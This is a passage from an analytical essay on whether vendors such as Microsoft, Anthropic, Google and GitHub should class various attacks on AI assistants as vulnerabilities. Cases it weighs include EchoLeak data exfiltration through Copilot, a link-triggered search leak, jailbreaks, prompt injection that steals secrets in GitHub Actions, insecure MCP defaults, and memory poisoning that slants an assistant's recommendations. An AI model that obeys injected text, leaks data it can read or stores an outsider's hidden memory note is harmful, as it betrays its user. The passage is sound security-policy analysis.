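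Blocking the ways data can leave also does nothing against attacks that don't need to extract data. A company that plants a note in an assistant's memory to influence the user's decisions doesn't need to take the user's data. The slanted summary in outcome B doesn't require taking data either.

### What would reverse each verdict?

Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a vulnerability, and could reverse that verdict only by requiring every vulnerability to involve a failed access check. Copilot had permission to read the data, so the leak would then count as expected behaviour. The same rule would exclude many of the most damaging attacks on assistants, which work because the assistant already has its user's permissions.

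The search leak would also fail that stricter test, but Microsoft could reject it on narrower grounds by treating a click as consent. Makers of coding tools similarly treat a developer's agreement to trust a project as consent. The comparison is poor, because the developer has at least answered a question about trust, while someone who clicks a link to a Microsoft page has no reason to think they are instructing an assistant.

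Russell's findings would count as vulnerabilities if Microsoft's criteria covered any way around a safeguard, or effects limited to the attacker's own session. Either change would also make a huge number of jailbreaks count. Russell's findings could have met the existing criteria if they had included something such as a working password in the system prompt, another customer's data, or a command that escaped the sandbox.

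In the GitHub Actions case, the companies' decisions to pay and not to disclose publicly depend on different criteria. The companies could have refused to pay if they held each team wholly responsible for what its automated jobs read. To justify a public advisory and a CVE, they would only have to treat the theft as a vulnerability in software they distribute. The existing CVE rules allow that, so the companies would need to change their practice more than the definition of a vulnerability.

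Anthropic would have to change its mind about MCP if designs that developers often use unsafely counted as vulnerable, even when safe use is possible. The CVE rule on insecure defaults partly supports this criterion, since it could apply to a software kit that accepts commands from anyone unless the developer adds a check. The rule fits the protocol itself less well, because a specification doesn't decide who may edit an application's settings.

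For recommendation poisoning to qualify as a vulnerability, Microsoft would have to count a lasting influence on an assistant's advice as a security impact. Google's rules already cover attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, so the same finding might qualify if someone demonstrated it in Gemini. Such influence is hard to judge, because companies try to influence people all the time and nobody can say how much bias in a recommendation is too much. An assessor could avoid measuring bias by checking whether an outsider's text had added a note to the user's saved memory without the user's knowledge, since anyone can inspect such a note, unlike the slant in a summary.
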